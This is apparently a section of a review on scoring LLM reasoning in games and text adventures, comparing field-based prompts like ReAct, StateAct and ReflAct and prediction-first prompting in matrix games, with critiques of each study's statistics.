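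Other studies have found the same pattern outside games. *ReasonIF* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions about their reasoning, found that many reasoning models obey instructions in their final answers but often ignore them in their reasoning. R1, for example, ignored an instruction to reason in fewer than five words but still answered correctly. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models, including R1, and found that explicit reasoning can make a model worse at following instructions such as a minimum length.

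So R1's 0.176 mostly measures compliance. Marking a missing field as a failure makes sense if people will read the fields to check a model's play. But R1's results against o1-preview are better evidence of whether it detects threats.

Lin and colleagues could have served both by reporting the share of turns with a readable entry and, separately, the F1 score on those turns alone. That F1 score could make a model look better than it is if the model leaves the fields out mainly in difficult positions.

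The looser prompt for reasoning models, which drops the strict sequence of steps, makes models harder to compare. If one model gets detailed checking instructions and another can work in its own way, a difference between their field scores reflects the prompts as well as the models.

### Scoring the result, the reasoning or the move

Outcome scores are slow to gather. A game of Pong in the tournament lasted 144 turns on average but produced only one result, which a single late slip can decide even in a well-played game. The same game produces 288 scored fields. These scores are partly redundant, because the ball barely moves between frames and a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but they still provide far more information than one win or loss.

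Few people would dispute the outcome of a game. Field scores are more open to dispute because they depend on how the designer has divided up the problem, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that no standard way of doing this exists. A model that uses a different but sound method can lose marks. Suppose a Connect Four position has two winning squares. A model that finds one, stops looking and plays it wins the game, but its F1 for that position is only 0.67. Listing the second square would have earned full marks without affecting the game. This matters more when developers use field scores as rewards in training, because the model then learns to produce the list.

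Outcomes also depend on which opponents the designer chooses. GPT-4o's score of 0.42 shows that it did well against these 16 models and a random player, but the same play would score lower if stronger models joined. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore had models play against fixed ladders of conventional game programs. Level 0 plays at random, and each level typically beats the one below in 70% to 90% of games. A model moves up when it wins at least half of its decisive games at its current level.

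Li and colleagues also reduced the effect of luck in card games by giving models the same set of shuffles and having them play from each seat equally often. This removes the largest source of luck, but their claim that it eliminates luck as a confounding factor is too strong, because the models' replies still vary from run to run.

Li and colleagues' prompts give the rules, the state and the legal moves but no method for choosing a move. They criticise GAMEBoT's prompts for supplying one, arguing that heavy structure may constrain a model's natural strategy. All the models they tested, including the smallest, consistently followed the rules and the reply format. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached level 4 or 5 in Gomoku, Ataxx, Reversi, poker and the card game Fight the Landlord. In chess, none of the five flagship models won a game at the level where it stopped.

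BotzoneBench logs the reasoning behind 177,047 moves but doesn't score it, and Li and colleagues use the logs only for case studies. In Mahjong, Gemini was the only model that explicitly added up the points a hand would score, for example 6 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10, where a winning hand needs at least 8. A program could check such sums, which would give an intermediate score without telling any model how to reason. This score would cover only the turns on which a model wrote a sum, so it could not compare models fairly by itself.

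### Reasoning logs and measures of behaviour

In *Game Reasoning Arena*, Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev (2025) ask the model for its reasoning and then its move, as two labelled entries. They classify the reasoning by keyword, with "block" or "prevent" counted as blocking, "fork" or "winning move" as winning logic, and "opponent" as opponent modelling. They report that models switch to blocking towards the end of tic-tac-toe games.

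These labels identify the topic of the reasoning, not whether it is correct. A sample reply in Game Reasoning Arena's documentation, *Prompting System*, happens to show the difference. The game is Kuhn poker, which uses only a Jack, a Queen and a King. The reply justifies a bet by stating that the Jack is the highest card, when it is the lowest. Because the reply mentions the opponent and winning, keyword matching would label it as a respectable kind of strategy. The bet is legal and defensible, since good players sometimes bluff with a Jack after the opponent checks. An outcome score might therefore reward it, and only a check against the ground truth would catch the error. A field for the highest card would be easy to mark.

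The same prompt has another form of R1's compliance problem. It first instructs the model to reply only with 0 or 1, then to explain its reasoning and return both entries. A model that followed the first instruction would leave no reasoning to sort. The extraction pattern printed in the documentation also cuts off the reasoning at the first apostrophe, so a sentence about "my opponent's card" would end after "opponent".

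*Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures behaviour instead of written reasoning. Its benchmark, AdvGameBench, has three games in which a model buys units or skills within a budget, a simulator plays out the battle, and the model may revise its plan for the next round. Besides wins, the benchmark records how often a model changes its plan after a bad result, how often a change leads to an improvement, and how often the plan exceeds the budget. With this method, designers don't have to decide which questions a good player would ask, and a model can't lose marks by omitting a field.

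However, some of these measures largely repeat the win rate. Across the 12 models, the share of successful corrections has a correlation of 0.96 with the win rate. This is unsurprising because turning a loss into a win counts as a successful correction, and strong models win more rounds anyway. Yuan and colleagues also stress a correlation of −0.95 between overspending and winning. But under their rules, a model forfeits the match if its plan exceeds the budget, so overspending lowers the win rate by definition.

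The name "over-correction risk rate" is also misleading, because the measure is the share of failures after which the model changed its plan, whether or not the change was sensible. Qwen-Plus changed its plan after 81.6% of failures and won 25.6% of its matches, while o3-mini changed its plan after 24.5% and won 74.7%. Yuan and colleagues read this as impulsive revision, but it could equally be that weak plans fail in more obvious ways and need changing more often. Models that revised more often tended to revise less successfully, but the correlation is moderate (r = −0.51) and, with 12 models, falls short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.093).

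Scoring each move against a computed solution is more direct and gives data on every turn without requiring the model to write anything. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) scored three open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters this way in five small games with hidden information, including two simplified forms of poker. They first computed a near-equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit by more than a tiny amount. After each move, they also asked the model, in a separate call that didn't show the move, how likely each of the opponent's possible hidden states was.

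They could then score the belief and the move separately. On average, the models would have had to shift 25% to 29% of their stated probability to match the correct values under equilibrium play. Their moves were best responses to their own stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% expected by chance.

Kingston and colleagues also checked whether the moves depended on the state. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium strategy varies its move, the model always made the same move from a given set of legal moves, regardless of the state. A model that always bets will sometimes be right, and a belief score reported beside its results would suggest a link between the two that can't exist. They therefore withhold the belief score when neither the belief nor the move responds to the state. GAMEBoT has no comparable check.

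Solutions of this kind are practical only for small games or with specialised software. They also assume that play continues at equilibrium, so a move that exploits a particular weak opponent can lose marks. The belief comes from a separate call after the move, so measuring it doesn't affect that move, but this design can't be used to test whether writing the belief first would have led to a better move.

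## Text adventures: writing down the goal, location and inventory before acting

Researchers have tested reasoning fields separately in text adventures, where a model types commands and reads a description of what happens. In ALFWorld, a household game, repeating the goal before each action improved results, while noting the current location and inventory added almost nothing. Lin and colleagues had earlier tested GAMEBoT's structured prompts only as a whole, so their board-game results don't show which part of a prompt helps.

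### ALFWorld and TextCraft

ALFWorld opens with a list of the furniture in a room and a task, such as putting a hot apple in the fridge. The model issues commands like "open fridge 1" or "heat apple 1 with microwave 1", and the game prints the result or "Nothing happens". There are six kinds of task: put an object somewhere, put two objects there, clean, heat or cool an object first, or examine one under a lamp. The usual test set has 134 tasks, with a limit of about 50 steps each, and only finished tasks count as successes. The model can't see what a cabinet holds until it goes there, so it has to search, which can fill the context with old observations if it takes many steps.

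TextCraft is a text version of crafting in Minecraft. The model has to make a target item using three commands (get, craft and inventory). Some ingredients must be crafted first, so the recipes are two to four levels deep. The test set has 100 tasks, with a limit of 40 steps.

### ReAct: a thought between actions

In 2022, Yao and colleagues tested their method, ReAct, on ALFWorld with PaLM-540B, a Google model. Each prompt contained two solved examples of the same kind of task. In the ReAct version, the examples included occasional thoughts about how to break down the goal, which steps were finished, what to do next or where an object might be. The action-only version left these thoughts out.

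Across six selections of examples, ReAct completed 57% of tasks on average and 71% at best. Its worst prompt completed 48%, more than the best action-only prompt, which completed 45%.

They also tried narrower thoughts that only broke down the current goal and stated the current subgoal. These thoughts left out when a subgoal was finished, what came next and where an object might be. The best of these prompts reached 53%, about a third of the way from the best action-only result to the best ReAct result. The content of the thoughts therefore seemed to matter, and a reminder of the current aim gave only part of the benefit.

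### StateAct: adding fields to the thought

*StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) adds fields to ReAct's examples. Before every action, the model writes the goal, its current location and inventory, and a thought, which can be "None". The table follows one of the examples in the prompt, starting when the agent finds the apple. The goal field is "put a hot apple in fridge" on every row, and the thoughts are shortened.

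| Location | Inventory | Thought | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| diningtable 1 | None | Found an apple, so take it | take apple 1 from diningtable 1 |
| diningtable 1 | apple 1 | Go to a microwave and heat it | go to microwave 1 |
| microwave 1 | apple 1 | None | heat apple 1 with microwave 1 |
| microwave 1 | apple 1 | Heated, so put it in the fridge | go to fridge 1 |
| fridge 1 | apple 1 | None | put apple 1 in/on fridge 1 |

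The goal field copies the task. The model can work out the location and inventory from its recent commands and the game's replies, which is easier than describing the state from an image, as some versions of Sokoban require. But these two fields omit some useful facts. The inventory lists "apple 1" both before and after the apple is heated, so the fact that it is hot appears only in the thought. This prompt also has no field for places the agent has already searched, although another example in the paper has one.

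With GPT-3.5, the action-only prompt completed 41% of ALFWorld tasks, ReAct 64% and StateAct 77%. If ReAct and StateAct were equally good and the two runs were independent, a gap this large would occur about 1.5% of the time. StateAct also beat ReAct with GPT-4o mini (72% against 68%) and Mixtral 8x22B (84% against 73%).

Rozanov and Rei report that StateAct needed an average of 19.11 steps per task, against 31.49 for ReAct. This gap partly reflects the difference in success rates, because failed games tend to run longer. ReAct also uses separate turns for its thoughts, while StateAct writes its thought and action in one reply. The step counts exclude ReAct's thought turns, but if those turns counted toward the step limit, ReAct had fewer turns left for actions.

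The study also scored StateAct's state fields against the true location and inventory, which a program updated whenever the game accepted a command. The fields matched 88% of the time. If the errors were spread evenly, a 19-step game would contain about two wrong entries.

### Which fields raise the success rate?

Rozanov and Rei then tested all eight combinations of goal, state (location and inventory) and thought. The results below are success rates averaged over five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

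| Written before the action | ALFWorld | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| State | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Goal | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Thought (ReAct) | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Goal and state | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| State and thought | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Goal and thought | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Goal, state and thought (StateAct) | 0.66 | 0.31 |

For each field, the eight prompts form four pairs that differ only in whether they include that field. Averaged over the four pairs in ALFWorld, the goal field added 8 percentage points and the thought field added 6 or 7, while the state field subtracted 1 or 2. StateAct without the state field does about as well as the full version.

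An accurate field therefore had almost no effect on the outcome score. The most likely reason is that the location and inventory were already in the recent text, so the model could use them without writing them out. The goal is also in the text, but it appears near the beginning of the task and gets further away with every step. If repeating the goal helps because of this distance, the program can insert it instead of having the model write it, as in the ALFWorld prompts of *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026).

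In TextCraft, by contrast, four of the seven prompts with something written before the action did worse than the action-only prompt. Writing the goal made little difference on average, and Rozanov and Rei suggest that players have to follow the recipes so closely that they don't need a reminder of it. Adding the state field lowered the score by 5 points without a thought, but raised it by 11 points with one. Perhaps an inventory helps only if the model then reasons about what is missing. Chance could shift these averages by about 5 points, so the smaller differences in both games mean little.

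The results behind these averages also vary widely between models. Qwen2.5-7B completed 31% of ALFWorld tasks with the action-only prompt, 10% with ReAct and 46% with StateAct. Without this model, StateAct's average lead over ReAct falls from 8 points to 1.5. Writing only the goal then does worse than ReAct (0.66 against 0.70), though better than the action-only prompt (0.56). With Mistral Small 24B, the state field alone lowered the success rate from 29% to 9%.

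There are other reasons for caution:

- Each result comes from a single run with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. A small change of wording might shift the results, and one run per prompt can't show by how much.
- Rozanov and Rei corrected minor errors in ReAct's examples while adding the fields. If only the StateAct prompt received the corrections, they may explain part of its lead.
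- The paper gives two ALFWorld results for Gemma 2 27B with all three fields, 0.68 and 0.76. The table above uses the lower one. With the higher one, the five-model average would be 0.68.

### Replacing the thoughts with placebo text

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, questioned whether the content of ReAct's thoughts matters. They changed the worked examples in the prompt but not the test tasks. In one version, they replaced every thought with a stock prompting phrase that had no information about the task. Other versions gave hindsight about mistakes instead of plans, or used examples from a different kind of task. The two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 tasks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

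| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Steps within thoughts reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Mistakes in hindsight | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Mistakes with explanations | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Placebo text | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
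| Both examples from a different kind of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts has minimal influence, and that success depends on how closely the examples resemble the task. The first conclusion fits the three GPT models, whose placebo and ReAct results differ by no more than chance could explain. It doesn't fit Claude 3 Opus, which completed 34 of 60 tasks with ordinary ReAct, the most of the four models, but only 18 with the placebo. Chance would produce a drop that large well under 1% of the time.

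The GPT models may also have gained little from useful thoughts because they often followed a thought with a command the game rejected. The action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experiment had no action-only prompt, so it can't show whether real or placebo thoughts were better than none.

The evidence on examples is stronger. Missing commands might explain part of the collapse in the last row, since the examples showed how to put an object somewhere and the task was to heat one. But missing commands can't explain all of it, because GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate also fell from 52% to 9% when the task was to put two objects somewhere and the examples showed only one, although both tasks use the same commands.

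*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) found a similar dependence on examples with newer models on 55 ALFWorld tasks. Removing the examples lowered GPT-4o's score from 89% to 5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 95% to 60%, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode from 89% to 71%. In a separate test with four models, removing the thoughts lowered scores by at most 11 points.

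Similarity between the examples and the test task can't explain StateAct's lead over ReAct, because both prompts used the same examples, always of the same kind as the test task. The similarity probably does raise both methods' success rates, and StateAct's might fall as sharply as ReAct's with examples of another task. The ablation also suggests that extra text alone isn't enough, because the goal and state fields both lengthen the reply but only the goal helped in ALFWorld. A direct test would replace the goal line with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

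### ReflAct and later comparisons

Two further studies compared action-only prompts, ReAct and a third format, ReflAct, which instructs the model to reflect on its state in relation to the goal before it acts. In a typical reflection, the model notes that the agent is at cabinet 2 and has found the spray bottle, which brings it closer to placing the bottle on the toilet. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the format, and *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested all three formats on newer models and added its own agent. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld tasks completed, and includes Zhou and colleagues' comparison with and without thoughts.

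| Study | Model | Action-only | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 66.4 |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 76.4 | 83.6 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.6 | 94.5 | – |
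| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | 80.0 | 83.6 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 94.5 | 89.1 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 81.3 | 86.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 67.2 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.6 | 84.3 | 86.6 |

ReAct beat the action-only prompt in ten of the eleven rows. The exception is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already reasons before its visible reply, so a second round of reasoning may be unnecessary. DeepSeek R1, the other reasoning model in Zhou and colleagues' test, completed only two more of the 55 tasks with visible thoughts than without them. Both results come from too few tasks to be reliable alone.

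The effect of what the model writes is harder to judge. ReflAct scored higher than ReAct in all seven comparisons, but its prompt changes how often the model thinks as well as what it thinks about. In the ALFWorld example printed by Kim and colleagues, ReAct writes a thought before three of the six actions, while ReflAct writes a reflection before all six. The gain is very large only for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V3.2, it is seven and three tasks out of 134, which could be chance. Liu and colleagues' GPT-4o scores for ReAct and ReflAct are identical to the earlier ones, so only their other two models clearly add evidence.

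Kim and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B state its location and possessions, its goal, or both, without relating them to each other. In ALFWorld, stating only the goal did worse than ReAct (20.9% against 29.1%), while stating the location and possessions did about as well, whether with the goal (29.9%) or without it (28.4%). Rozanov and Rei's goal field alone beat ReAct on average, but that lead depended on Qwen2.5-7B. Without that model, both studies found that a bare reminder of the goal is worse than a free thought.

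Their evidence also suggests that thoughts influence actions, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. In one position, they changed only the thought. A relevant thought concentrated the model's probabilities on suitable actions, and a wrong one shifted them towards unsuitable actions. Verma and colleagues' experiment lacks this kind of editing test, though the test here covers only one position. With GPT-4o, some tasks failed only with ReAct and others only with the action-only prompt, so thinking caused some failures and prevented others.

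### When a program acts on the fields

Liu and colleagues' own agent, the Verify-Backtrack Loop, uses fields to change the goal the model is working on. In separate calls, the model states in a fixed format whether the current subgoal serves the overall task and whether it is possible now. For example, if the subgoal is to heat an apple that the agent isn't holding, the model can name "pick up the apple" as a missing step, and the program makes that the current subgoal. After two failures in a row, the program asks the model for the cause in another call, then adds a step, tries again or returns to the previous subgoal.

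This agent completed 87.3% of ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3.5-9B and 94.8% with both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2. It beat ReflAct by one task with Qwen3.5-9B, two with GPT-4o and eleven with DeepSeek-V3.2, so only the DeepSeek gain is sizeable. Without the diagnosis of failures, the agent did slightly worse than plain ReAct with all three models. Without the check on subgoals, its completion rate with Qwen3.5-9B fell to 76.1%, also below ReAct. Listing subgoals may therefore reduce performance if nothing corrects the list.

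ALFWorld is becoming less useful for such comparisons. A score of 94.8% leaves only seven tasks unsolved, and *GraphHCA* (2026) reports about 95% for a model with just 1.5 billion parameters after training on the game. ReAct scores also vary widely between studies. Qwen2.5-32B reached 89% in Rozanov and Rei's tests, but the much larger Qwen3-235B reached only 61% in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), where Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 often got stuck repeating commands that the game didn't recognise. Comparing formats across studies is therefore unreliable, even when the formats are all called ReAct.

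A more useful state field might record where the missing object could still be. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used a program to keep this record. The program starts by treating every hiding place as equally likely, rules out each one that the agent searches without success, and spreads the probability over the rest. With ten places, each has a 1 in 10 chance at first, and after one failed search each of the remaining nine has a 1 in 9 chance. The model can query the program for an object's possible locations before it acts. Kumar and colleagues report that access to these beliefs improved results, but they wrote the tracking rules by hand for each game. Their experiment therefore tests the value of correct information, but not whether a model could keep such a record accurately itself.

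## Matrix games: predicting the opponent before choosing

In a matrix game, two players choose at the same time, so the natural field is a prediction of the other player's move. The location and inventory fields in text adventures, by contrast, record facts that the game has already shown. GPT-4 coordinated better with a simple partner when it had to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. Several open models gained little or played worse, often because they predicted the partner's move correctly and then chose a move that didn't fit the prediction.

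### Payoffs, beliefs and best responses

A payoff matrix lists what each player earns for every combination of choices. In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use these payoffs, with the player's points first and the partner's second:

| | Partner chooses J | Partner chooses F |
|---|---|---|
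| Player chooses J | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Player chooses F | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

If the player believes the partner will choose J with probability p, J earns 10p on average and F earns 7(1 − p). J is the best response when p is above 7/17, or about 0.41.

In repeated play, the same two players meet for many rounds and remember the earlier ones. Suppose the partner alternates between J and F, starting with J. A player who notices the pattern knows the partner's next choice, and the best response is to match it. Over ten rounds, matching every time earns 5 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 85 points, while always choosing J earns 50.

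A field that names only the most likely move can lead the model to choose the worse option. If the partner chooses F 55% of the time, the prediction is "F", and matching it earns 0.55 × 7 = 3.85 points on average. Choosing J would earn an average of 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. A field for the probability of each move avoids this problem.

In some games, the prediction doesn't affect the best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. With Riemer and colleagues' payoffs, two cooperators earn 8 each and two defectors earn 5 each, while a lone defector earns 10 and the other player nothing. Defecting therefore earns more in any single round, whatever the partner does. Over many rounds, though, it can earn less. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies its opponent's previous move, constant cooperation earns 8 per round and constant defection only about 5.

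### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes against a program that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. The prompt gave the rules and the history and allowed a one-token answer. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option, so it earned nothing in every second round. It still didn't alternate when the researchers reordered or renamed the options or changed the payoffs.

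GPT-4 could nevertheless recognise the pattern. When asked to predict the partner's next move, it was correct from round 5 onward as a player and from round 3 onward as an outside observer. Akata and colleagues then had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method now known as social chain of thought, and it alternated from round 6. With the payoffs above, a player who chose J for five rounds and then matched the partner would earn 71 points.

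This is thin evidence. GPT-4 ran at temperature 0, which makes its replies nearly deterministic, so the result rests on about five moves in one game. The prompt also encouraged the model to imagine possible actions and their outcomes, and the study did not compare this prompt with ordinary free reasoning. The 2023 version had no human players, but the version later published in *Nature Human Behaviour* added them and reported that the same prompt also improved coordination with people.

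In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its opponent would defect once and then always cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round. Defecting earns the most points against an opponent who will cooperate regardless, so this result does not show that GPT-4 failed to use the information.

### The inspection game: higher payoffs without accurate predictions

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. In its inspection game, the model plays an employee who works or shirks, and a program plays an employer who inspects or doesn't. The paper's formulas imply that the employee earns 50 cents for working when inspected or shirking when not inspected, and nothing otherwise. Choosing by coin toss would earn an average of 25 cents per round. The employer learns from the employee's choices and exploits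 habits.

Each game lasted 150 rounds, and the prompt showed the ten most recent. Most conditions had about 50 games. The table gives the average payoff per round in cents.

| Player | Action-only prompt | Predict first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek (chat model) | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
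| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – | – |
| People | about 27 | – | – |

Predicting the opponent's choice first raised payoffs by 7 to 9 cents, but only GPT-4.1 clearly did better than a coin toss as a result. With the action-only prompt, DeepSeek worked in just 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, which made them easy to catch. With the prediction, they worked in 40% and 47% of rounds. Much of the gain probably came from no longer making the same choice almost every round. Gemini gained 8 cents even though most of its predictions were wrong. Comparing these results with a prompt that only told the model to vary its choices would show how much the prediction itself adds.

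Sohail and colleagues also describe the predict-first prompt in two ways. In one, the model predicts the opponent's move and then chooses its own, while in the other, the prediction automatically determines the matching choice. If the second description is accurate, the models could not have ignored their predictions.

They then fitted several simple learning rules to the choices to see which described them best:

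- Reinforcement learning repeats whatever has paid well and ignores the opponent.
- Fictitious play estimates how often the employer inspects and responds to that. After each round, the believed probability p of no inspection becomes p + η(x − p), where x is 1 if the employer didn't inspect and 0 if it did, and η sets the speed of learning. If p is 0.5 and η is 0.3, one round without an inspection raises p to 0.65. Shirking then earns 32.5 cents on average and working 17.5.
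- Influence play also allows for the way the player's own choices change what the employer expects.

Influence play was the learning rule that best fitted the choices of people and GPT-5. With the predict-first prompt, the best-fitting rule changed from reinforcement learning to fictitious play for DeepSeek, and from reinforcement learning to influence play for GPT-4.1. For Gemini, no learning rule fitted better than a fixed rate of working without the prompt, but influence play fitted best with it.

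These shifts show that the choices began to depend on the opponent's behaviour, but the starting points mean little. The reinforcement-learning rule fitted to DeepSeek would have worked in 66% of rounds, compared with the actual 1.4%. A rule can also fit a model's choices well without describing how the model reasons, as Gemini's poor predictions suggest.

The benefit didn't carry over to rock-paper-scissors, where Sohail and colleagues tested DeepSeek against programs of three levels of sophistication. Predicting the opponent's move first didn't change DeepSeek's average payoff, but it made the payoff fall less as the opponents became more sophisticated. This implies that DeepSeek did better against the most sophisticated opponent, and worse against the least sophisticated, than it did without predicting.

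### Accurate predictions, poor responses

Riemer and colleagues measured prediction and response separately. Prediction accuracy is the share of rounds in which the model correctly names the partner's move. For the quality of the response they use regret per round:

regret = (1/T) · Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here T is the number of rounds, rₜ is what the model earned in round t, and r*ₜ is what the best strategy against that partner would have earned. They also calculated the regret of a program that always plays the best response to the model's predictions.

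The simplest partners made the same choice for 100 rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, random play has a regret of 1 against such a partner. Llama 2 70B predicted the partner's move 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97. A program acting on the model's predictions would have had a regret of 0.05.

Riemer and colleagues then added the model's prediction of the opponent's action to the prompt before the model chose its own. They obtained the prediction either by asking the model a question or by finding the continuation of the game record to which it assigned the highest probability. The table shows regret per round (lower is better), with prediction accuracy in brackets.

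| Model and game | Action-only | Step by step | Predict first (question) | Predict first (continuation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, rock-paper-scissors | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.68 (59%) | 0.64 (92%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Battle of the Sexes | 2.52 | 2.17 | 2.56 (70%) | 2.08 (97%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.37 | 0.96 | 1.57 (68%) | 1.10 (97%) |
| Llama 3 70B, rock-paper-scissors | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.26 (64%) | 0.38 (93%) |
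| Llama 3 70B, Battle of the Sexes | 1.39 | 2.48 | 1.61 (85%) | 3.44 (89%) |
| Llama 3 70B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.55 (78%) | 0.80 (88%) |
| Mistral Large 2, rock-paper-scissors | 0.18 | – | 0.13 (95%) | – |
| Mistral Large 2, Battle of the Sexes | 1.96 | – | 1.72 (95%) | – |
| Mistral Large 2, Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.69 | – | 0.59 (91%) | – |

Predicting first gave lower regret than the action-only prompt in 12 of 15 comparisons, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. It had lower regret than the "step by step" prompt in only 5 of 12, so a prediction field was no better overall than free reasoning.

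Llama 3 did badly in Battle of the Sexes. Its average regret was 3.44 with predictions that were 89% correct, barely better than the 3.5 that a player who always chose J would have if half the partners always chose F. In all three games, it also played worse with the more accurate set of predictions than with the less accurate one.

Even telling Llama 3 its partner's actual next move didn't help much in Battle of the Sexes, where its regret was 1.34, about the same as with the action-only prompt. Adding an instruction to maximise its points lowered this to 0.79. In rock-paper-scissors, removing the past rounds from the prompt with this instruction raised regret from 0.15 to 1.28, worse than random play, although the prompt still gave the payoffs and the partner's next move. Llama 3 was probably relying on which of its past moves had scored well, and couldn't reliably work out the best reply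 from the payoffs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is always best against a partner whose move never changes, so predicting that move can't improve the choice. Mixtral's large gain in this game must have come from something else, such as the rewording of the question. Riemer and colleagues also report regrets well above zero here for the program that responds perfectly to predictions. Under their own payoffs, that regret should be exactly zero, so those figures are unreliable.

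Partners that react are harder still. Riemer and colleagues tested the same three models against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar reactive programs in the other two games. Predicting first (by continuation) lowered regret in five of nine cases and raised it in four, compared with the action-only prompt. Against tit-for-tat, a model that plays the best response to each predicted move will defect every time and lose the benefits of cooperation.

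DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason, showed the opposite pattern. In rock-paper-scissors against a partner that never changed its move, it had a regret of only 0.07, but it correctly predicted that move just 64% of the time when asked separately. Acting on those predictions would have given a regret of 0.54. Requiring a model like this to write a prediction before choosing could therefore make its play worse if it acted on the prediction.

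### Does the move fit the stated belief?

Prediction accuracy measures how well the model's belief matches the opponent's actual move, while best-response consistency measures whether the model's own move is a best response to that belief, even if the belief is wrong. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) counts a move a as consistent with a stated belief b if a belongs to BR(b), the set of moves with the highest payoff against b.

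In one of their games, two players each choose a whole number from 50 to 70 and earn that number of points. A player earns 24 extra for choosing exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 extra for exactly 1 less. Suppose a model writes that its opponent will choose 60:

| Model's move | Payoff if the opponent chooses 60 |
|---|---|
| 58 | 58 + 24 = 82 |
| 59 | 59 + 8 = 67 |
| 70 | 70 |

Only 58 is consistent with the belief. If the opponent actually chooses 62, then 58 is still consistent with it, but the best move would have been 60.

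The game also measures how many steps ahead a player reasons. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and chooses 70. A level-1 player expects this and chooses 68, and a level-2 player chooses 66, and so on. Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro in four games of this kind, against opponents at levels 0 to 9. Claude Opus 4.8 extracted the models' stated beliefs from their written reasoning.

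When the prompt described the opponent's level, the models' moves closely matched their beliefs at almost every depth. Sonnet 4.6 made the correct move in only 41% to 54% of trials, depending on the game, compared with 71% to 93% for the other models. It typically stopped one level too early and then responded correctly to the wrong belief. The match between beliefs and moves is probably somewhat overstated, because Zhang and Sarkar could compare only trials with a clear belief and move. It is still much closer than in the small hidden-information games of Kingston and colleagues, whose older and smaller models responded to their own beliefs only slightly more often than chance.

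In a second condition, the models had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves. Accuracy was 81% to 91% in the number game above, but below 3% in a bargaining game. Against the deepest opponent in the number game, the models recognised that it usually chose 52. Yet in 64 of 80 trials they chose 70 instead of the expected 50. Zhang and Sarkar count this as an error, and it resembles the knowing–doing gap.

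The opponent's past moves contained deliberate randomness. By the study's formula, this opponent chooses 52 only about 76% of the time, so 50, the choice marked correct, earns about 68.3 points on average. The models chose 70, which always earns at least 70 points.

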